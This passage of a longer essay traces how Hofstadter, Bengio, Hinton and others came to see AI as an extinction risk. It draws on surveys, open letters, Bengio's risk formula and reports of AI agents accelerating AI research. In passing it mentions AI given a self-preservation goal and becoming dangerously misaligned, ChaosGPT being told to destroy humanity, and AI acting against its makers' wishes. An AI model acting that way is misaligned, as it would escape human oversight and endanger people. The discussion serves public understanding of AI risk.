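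Each of those steps is debatable. A weather station's readings also track the world, but few people would say it has ideas. Hofstadter himself called the argument a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it the machines had gone.

Hofstadter said he changed his mind because things computers were not supposed to do had "started toppling", one after another and at an accelerating pace. His examples were Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess, programs that beat the best Go players, better translation, intelligible answers to hard questions, and poetry. When the columnist David Brooks called him for *‘Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’* (2023), he gave a reason closer to his own research. He has long argued that intelligence is the ability to find the essence of a situation, mostly by analogy. He told Brooks that AI could not do this reliably two years earlier, but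 now did it all the time. He did not credit Bostrom, Russell or any argument about instrumental goals. He had seen an interview in which Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work, but he mentioned it only at the end, when the host asked about past fears.

The design of the new systems also surprised Hofstadter. His theory of the self depends on loops, in which a system perceives and represents itself, but signals in a language model run only from input to output. He said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a LessWrong post, brought the interview to wider notice, and readers replied that language models do have a loop. The model produces one token, the program adds it to the text, and the model processes the longer text to produce the next. One reader compared this to writing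 down one's thoughts and rereading them. Nobody knows how closely this resembles the loops in a brain, but Hofstadter may have given up more of his theory than the evidence required.

### An older fear

Hofstadter's change looks less sudden given what he had been saying in private. In a 2019 book, his former doctoral student Melanie Mitchell, who later argued on LeCun's side in the Toronto debate, wrote that he told a group of Google engineers in May 2014, "I am terrified." A program called EMI had composed a mazurka in the style of Chopin. At a lecture Hofstadter gave at a leading music school, a pianist played it alongside a real Chopin mazurka, and many of the faculty mistook the imitation for the original.

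Hofstadter was afraid then that creativity might turn out to be easy to mechanize. If a small chip could do what Chopin did, he told Mitchell, it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about. He also feared that machines might overtake people without warning, but he was very sceptical that it would happen soon. By 2023 the progress of language models had removed much of that scepticism. His fear came before this change of mind, whereas Bengio describes the argument coming first and the fear later.

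Mitchell had studied analogy with Hofstadter and heard his worries firsthand for years, but she did not come to share them. She had seen the same models he had, so the models alone do not explain why he changed his mind.

### Two opinions in the same fortnight

Hofstadter's later statements are mixed. In July 2023, within days of the interview, he published another essay in *The Atlantic*, after a reader sent him a text that GPT-4 had written in his voice. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) quotes him as finding such models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakery. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reports that he called the text "a travesty from top to bottom". The danger he described there was that people would treat a system with no experience of the world as an authority on it.

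A person can fear both that a machine is unreliable now and that it may be far more intelligent than people in ten years. Hofstadter's statements about the machines themselves are harder to reconcile. He told Kim that there was probably some thinking behind the words, but in the essay he wrote of a chatbot "chatting randomly away at dazzling speed".

In July 2025 Hofstadter sounded more like he had in 2022. Many people had written to him believing that a chatbot had become conscious, and Marcus printed one of his replies in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* Hofstadter wrote that the passages his correspondent had sent contained nothing like genuine thinking, only "words being thrown about in a glib fashion", and that the models had absorbed thousands of stories about conscious robots. He may have been judging only passages of that kind. He did not mention the danger to humanity in the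 letter, so it is unclear whether he was still afraid.

Hofstadter's case is good evidence that language models could shake a convinced sceptic, but weaker evidence about how people come to accept the control problem, because he never explained how machines might escape human control. He also proposed little. When the host asked what people could learn from the discovery of fire, he said "caution", then added that they might already have set the forest alight.

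### Few other documented changes

Besides these men, very few senior machine learning researchers have made both a dated statement that the risk deserved no worry and a later one, between 2023 and late 2026, that it calls for action. None of these other cases is as well documented as Bengio's and Hinton's. Many well-known researchers signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but most had said nothing in public about the risk before, so their signatures don't show a change of mind. Others had been worried all along. David Krueger and Roger Grosse, for example, were already afraid when they talked to Bengio and Hinton, so they influenced other people's reversals but didn't change their own minds.

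Shifts toward less concern are just as rare. Bengio comes closest, having grown more optimistic since 2025, but only about one technical solution. The views of LeCun, Ng and Etzioni have changed little.

This group is far too small to support a claim about the field. It is also skewed, because journalists seek out famous people who have changed their minds, while less famous researchers who start or stop worrying have no reason to announce it. A roundup by *IEEE Spectrum*, which The Decoder cited in July 2023, found that only 4 of 22 leading AI experts thought AI could end the world, while 8 thought large language models could lead to human-level AI. The roundup covers the experts' views that summer but not their earlier ones.

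Larger surveys can show whether average opinion moved. In 2022 and again in late 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, Katja Grace and colleagues polled researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The date by which respondents gave machines even odds of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent both times. This combination of much shorter timelines and a nearly unchanged estimate of the danger is closer to LeCun's views than to Bengio's or Hinton's. But the answers were anonymous and many of the respondents were different people, so the surveys cannot show how many individuals changed their minds, or why.

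## Books, language models or personal reflection: what the cases show about causes

The best evidence on causes comes from six men whose views before and after ChatGPT are on record. Three of them became alarmed in 2023.

| | Earlier objection | Book he read or answered | Trigger he named | Date of change | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Human-level AI was decades to centuries away | *Human Compatible*, in preprint, 2019 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Winter and spring 2023 | Signed three open letters, turned his research to safety, founded LawZero |
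| Hinton | It was far off, and other dangers were bigger | None on record, but he talked with Bostrom in 2015 | Digital copies can pool what they learn; progress in language models | Early 2023 | Left Google, signed two open letters, called for strict regulation |
| Hofstadter | Programs understood nothing, and machine minds were a long way off | Older books by Kurzweil and Moravec | A run of achievements up to GPT-4 | By June 2023 | Gave interviews and wrote essays |
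| Ng | Nobody could usefully work on it yet | None on record | None | No reversal | Opposed broad rules, asked Congress to fund studies of the risk |
| LeCun | Engineers would keep control | None on record, but he debated Russell in 2019 | None | No reversal | Founded a company to build a different kind of AI |
| Etzioni | It was far off, and there would be warning signs | *Superintelligence*, which he answered in print in 2016 | None, though one of his warning signs appeared | No reversal | Recommended limits on what AI systems can access |

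### Books

Reading one of the books was not enough by itself. Bengio accepted Russell's argument in 2019 but carried on with his research for more than three years, and Etzioni answered *Superintelligence* without coming to share its conclusion. Hofstadter knew books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec that predicted machines would overtake people within decades, and he organised a public discussion of them at Stanford in 2000, but he remained sceptical for another twenty years. Reading a book does not seem to have been necessary either, since Hinton has not credited one in his accounts of his change of mind.

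A book can still matter to someone who is not ready to act on it. Russell's book at least helped Bengio explain the danger. Bengio told Lovely in the Obsolete interview that people have to read about the topic before they start to understand the risks. When he began arguing with colleagues in 2023, he used Russell's examples. He wrote his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a dialogue between a sceptic and a worried researcher, partly because he hoped someone would convince him not to worry. The worried researcher borrows Russell's comparison with fossil fuel companies and his point that people are driving gorillas towards extinction as a side effect of other goals.

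Readers of the books may also have influenced people who never read them. In his August 2023 essay, Bengio credits Allan Dafoe with the distinction between caution in scientific claims and caution in decisions, which he illustrates with Fermi and Szilard. Dafoe had defended Bostrom's book against Etzioni in 2016 and later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Other influences are harder to trace. Krueger was already worried in 2012, two years before *Superintelligence* appeared, so the book cannot have started his long campaign to persuade Bengio. In the 2024 interview that Digital Watch transcribed, Hinton told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that Grosse was scared but did not say why.

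The books may have helped bring about the language models. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Sam Altman praised it on his blog early the next year. In December 2015 they and others founded OpenAI, partly because they feared that a less careful company would reach human-level AI first. Seven years later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lovely described to Bengio a pattern in which somebody worries about AI, decides that somebody else will build it anyway, and so tries to build it first. If Bostrom's book encouraged the founding of OpenAI, it contributed to the evidence that later changed Bengio's mind. Other companies would probably have built similar models eventually, since the transformer came from Google, but it might have taken them until after 2022.

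### Language models

The timing favours language models much more strongly as the cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and all three men had announced their change of mind by the end of June. The arguments about control had already been in print for years. Bengio told Lovely that "the reality of GPT forced me to reassess my projections".

The three did not change their minds independently, though. Bengio adopted Hinton's argument about digital copies, and Hofstadter had seen an interview with Hinton before giving his own. All three also lived through the same months of headlines and open letters. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three separate conclusions would be.

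Ng, LeCun and Etzioni saw the same language models and were not alarmed. Bengio guessed in autumn 2023 that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention to the risk had risen from 0.1 per cent to perhaps 5 per cent, which would mean that most of their colleagues were not alarmed either. His essay draws a good analogy with fitting models to data, where several models can fit equally well and still give very different predictions for cases unlike any in the data. Nobody has data on machines that are smarter than people in every way, so researchers who agree about ChatGPT can disagree about what comes after it.

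Each man's reaction to ChatGPT also depended on which abilities he had expected to be difficult for machines. Bengio had wanted a program that could answer any question about a paragraph, Hinton had expected reasoning to come late, and Hofstadter had looked for analogies. Language models surprised all three in these areas. Ng is still waiting for machines that learn as efficiently as people, and LeCun for machines that understand the physical world. Etzioni was not alarmed even though the models passed his conversation test, and one exception among only six people weakens the pattern considerably.

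### Personal reflection

Bengio's explanation in terms of motives and emotions is harder to test, because almost all the evidence for it comes from him. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes experiments in which people gave confident but wrong reasons for their own choices. In one, shoppers were asked to pick the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Bengio has thought about his decision much more carefully than the shoppers thought about theirs, but he cannot observe what he would have done without a grandchild.

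His conduct before 2023 provides some evidence that does not rely on his memory. He helped to start the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, in 2017 and 2018. From 2020 to 2022 he led a working group on responsible AI for the Global Partnership on AI, which brings together governments and experts. He was therefore already willing to talk publicly about the harms of AI, so general reluctance does not explain why he said so little about extinction. His public record fits two other explanations. He may have avoided the subject because it threatened his view of his own work, as he now believes, or he may simply have thought the danger was remote.

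Emotion played a smaller role in the other cases. Hinton spoke out even though he said he had not absorbed the danger emotionally. Hofstadter was depressed about it almost every day but did little beyond giving interviews and writing essays, whereas Bengio reorganised his working life.

### Bengio's formula

Bengio's FAQ includes a poll that helps to show how a book and a shorter timeline could work together. He asks experts for the probabilities of four statements, all of which assume that society makes no relevant change to its rules:

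- A: Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI cheaply enough for a midsize company. By "superhuman" he means that it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks.
- B: If A is true, somebody will deliberately give such an AI a task that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- C: If A is true, somebody will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of self-preservation.
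- D: Even if A happens and then B or C, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

PA depends on the timeline, because A has a ten-year limit. The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Bengio calculates it by multiplying the chance that B does not happen by the chance that C does not, then subtracting the product from 1. This is exact only if B and C are independent once A is true. The last factor is the chance that defences fail.

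Suppose PB is 0.1 and PD is 0.5. A researcher who thinks superhuman AI is far off and easy to control might start with PA at 0.05 and PC at 0.02. A book that convinces him control is hard could raise PC to 0.3, and a surprising language model could raise PA to 0.9. These values are only illustrations, and they give the following risks:

| | Control seems easy (PC = 0.02) | Control seems hard (PC = 0.3) |
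|---|---|---|
| Long timeline (PA = 0.05) | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Short timeline (PA = 0.9) | 0.053 | 0.167 |

For the last figure, the middle factor is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37, and 0.9 × 0.37 × 0.5 is about 0.167.

The book's lesson roughly triples the researcher's estimate of the risk on either timeline. That adds only 0.6 percentage points if he believes the long timeline, but more than 11 if he believes the short one. The book therefore accounts for about 4 per cent of the total increase if he reads it first, as Bengio did, and about 69 per cent if he shortens his timeline first. His final beliefs are the same in either order, so the book has no fixed share of the increase. Averaging the two percentages would give a single figure, but the choice to average would only be a convention.

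The answer also depends on how much risk Bengio needs to see before he acts. If he acts at 10 per cent, he needs both the book and the shorter timeline. At 5 per cent, the shorter timeline is enough and the book makes no difference. At half a per cent, the book alone is enough. Bengio did not act in 2019, which counts against the lowest threshold in this example, but nothing he has said shows which of the other two is right.

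The illustration exaggerates the change in his timeline. If he expected superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years, a reasonable value for PA would be between a third and a half. At 0.4, the final risk would be about 0.07 instead of 0.167, but it would still be hard to divide the credit.

The example also assumes that misuse is unlikely. Yet one person on Earth is enough to make statement B true, and in 2023 somebody had already told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, although as a joke. With PB and PA both at 0.9, the same change in PC raises the risk only from 0.41 to 0.42. Russell's argument about control would therefore change little in the risk estimate of someone who is nearly certain that people will misuse superhuman AI.

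LeCun's calm also fits this formula. He expects defensive AI to beat any machine that goes wrong, which implies a PD close to 1. With a PD of 0.999, even a PA of 0.9 and a PC of 0.3 give a risk of about 1 in 3,000. Better language models can raise PA, but that won't alarm someone who thinks the other factors are tiny.

### Three open letters

Signatures are dated, so they show what people were willing to endorse more reliably than memories do. Three letters from 2023 and 2025 contained very different requests.

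In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records that Bengio co-signed it on 29 March. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories that day, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Decoder found Russell, Marcus and three DeepMind researchers on the list, but nobody from OpenAI. The early list contained some false names, and LeCun had to deny that he had signed. He said he disagreed with the letter's premise, and the following week he and Ng held an online discussion about why a pause was a bad idea.

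The extinction statement of May 2023 ranked the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but asked for no particular policy. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. The New York Times counted more than 350 signatories in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Decoder noted that Meta was missing. Andrew Barto also signed, but Richard Sutton, with whom he wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, has argued against preventing machines from succeeding us.

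In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed it, along with people from well outside the field, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

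| | Pause, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence ban, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hinton | No | Yes | Yes |
| Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | No | Yes | No |
| LeCun, Ng | No | No | No |

Hinton also changed his mind about policy. He refused to sign a call for a six-month pause, but two and a half years later he endorsed a ban with no end date. The company heads signed only the statement that did not require them to do anything.

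### The old forecasts in late 2026

Between 2015 and 2018, Ng estimated that dangerous AI was hundreds or even thousands of years away, Hinton expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070", and LeCun thought it might take 50 or 100 years. None of these forecasts has been proved wrong, because none of the dates has arrived, but Ng's longest estimates now look untenable and the others doubtful.

The most relevant evidence is about AI research, since a machine that could do AI research by itself could begin Good's intelligence explosion. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much coding agents were speeding up the company's own research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.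 For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers had also changed which tasks they handed over, so part of the improvement may come from better choices of task.

OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the main ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 per cent of research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, although Claude supplied some of the ratings used to calculate this figure.

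METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative.

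The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, took METR's estimate very seriously. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that three months earlier even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would be more than forty years before Hinton's earliest date.

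However, these forecasters often change their minds. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, put his median year for AGI at 2027 in January 2025, 2028 in February and the end of 2029 by August, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. If a model's forecast from three months ago made the present so unlikely, its forecast for next year deserves some doubt.

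Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks people read too much into figures like Anthropic's. He argues that handing tasks to AI is different from automating a whole process, and that neither necessarily speeds up progress, let alone causes an intelligence explosion. Many software companies now have AI write almost all their code, but they release software only moderately faster. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck in research too, because the work that connects one task to the next is hard to specify. If he is right, LeCun's forecast of many decades could still prove correct. But a wait of hundreds or thousands of years is already hard to reconcile with a machine that does a quarter of a laboratory's research under supervision.

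### Criticism of the men who changed their minds

Bengio and Hinton may remember their changes of mind as neater than they were. Interviewers recorded what both men thought before 2023, so it is clear that their views changed, but the details are less certain. For example, in the FAQ, Bengio gave a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 20 years for *superhuman* AI. In the August essay, he gave the same range for *human-level* AI, with 90 per cent confidence. He probably based these numbers on a strong impression rather than a calculation.

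Some critics ask why Hinton waited until he was retiring to speak out. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal and a former Google employee, told Fast Company in May 2023 that he was on a "redemption tour" and had not shown up for people like Timnit Gebru when they took real risks. Gebru, who helped lead research on AI ethics at Google, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, although Google described her departure as a resignation. Whittaker's criticism of Hinton's courage is fair, but it does not explain why he changed his mind.

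Whether people work for a company may affect when they speak, but it does not reliably predict what they believe. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement while running AI companies. Melanie Mitchell, an academic, remained unpersuaded, and LeCun's views stayed the same after he left Meta.

Hinton seems to enjoy being in a minority. When he told Nicholas Thompson that machines already have subjective experience, he said he was "always very happy" to hold a belief so different from everyone else's. That temperament helped him persist with neural networks when most of the field had given up on them. It could also make an unpopular warning more attractive to him.

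Prestige has probably affected audiences more than the pioneers. *Social proof of existential risks from AGI*, a post on LessWrong, lists eminent people who take the danger seriously, including Bengio, Hinton and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Many of them appear because they signed the same one-sentence statement, so the list contains less independent evidence than its length suggests. A Turing Award is good evidence that someone understands how neural networks learn, but weaker evidence that he can predict how governments or superintelligent machines will behave. It also gives no reason to believe Hinton over LeCun, since they shared it.

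The sceptic in Bengio's FAQ suggests that talk of superhuman AI is hype that benefits a few experts and companies. The signatures give some support to this claim about the companies, since their leaders signed neither of the two letters that would have restricted their work. Those leaders may have wanted publicity, or they may have been worried but thought it useless to stop while their rivals continued. Neither motive explains why Bengio and Hinton signed the ban.

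A more radical criticism holds that the extinction argument works as an ideology, whatever anyone's motives. This criticism draws on Whittaker and on Shoshana Zuboff, who uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for businesses that profit from collecting personal data. On this view, the extinction argument turns attention to machines that do not exist and away from the few companies that control ever more data and computing power. It also helps to justify enormous investments by making the companies' products seem almost limitlessly powerful.

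Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using online experiments with about 10,800 people. Headlines about AI catastrophes made readers more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence that such headlines don't distract the public, though lawmakers and research funders may behave differently. Bengio argues that worry about extinction has helped speed up regulation of current harms too. He also argues that nobody ignores future sea level rise just because climate change is already causing droughts.

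An argument can serve powerful interests and still be true. In 2025, critics could reasonably object that nobody had observed AI driving its own sustained improvement or pursuing a strategy against its makers' wishes. The break-in at Hugging Face and METR's estimate have since weakened this objection, although neither shows AI improving itself without people.

The criticism applies more to Bengio's proposals than to his motives. In the FAQ he suggests limiting access to the most powerful general models and keeping their code and weights private, which could strengthen the companies that already own such models. He is aware of this danger and would prefer neutral international organisations to control the models. Governments have not yet created such an organisation, so for now these limits would leave the models with the companies that built them.
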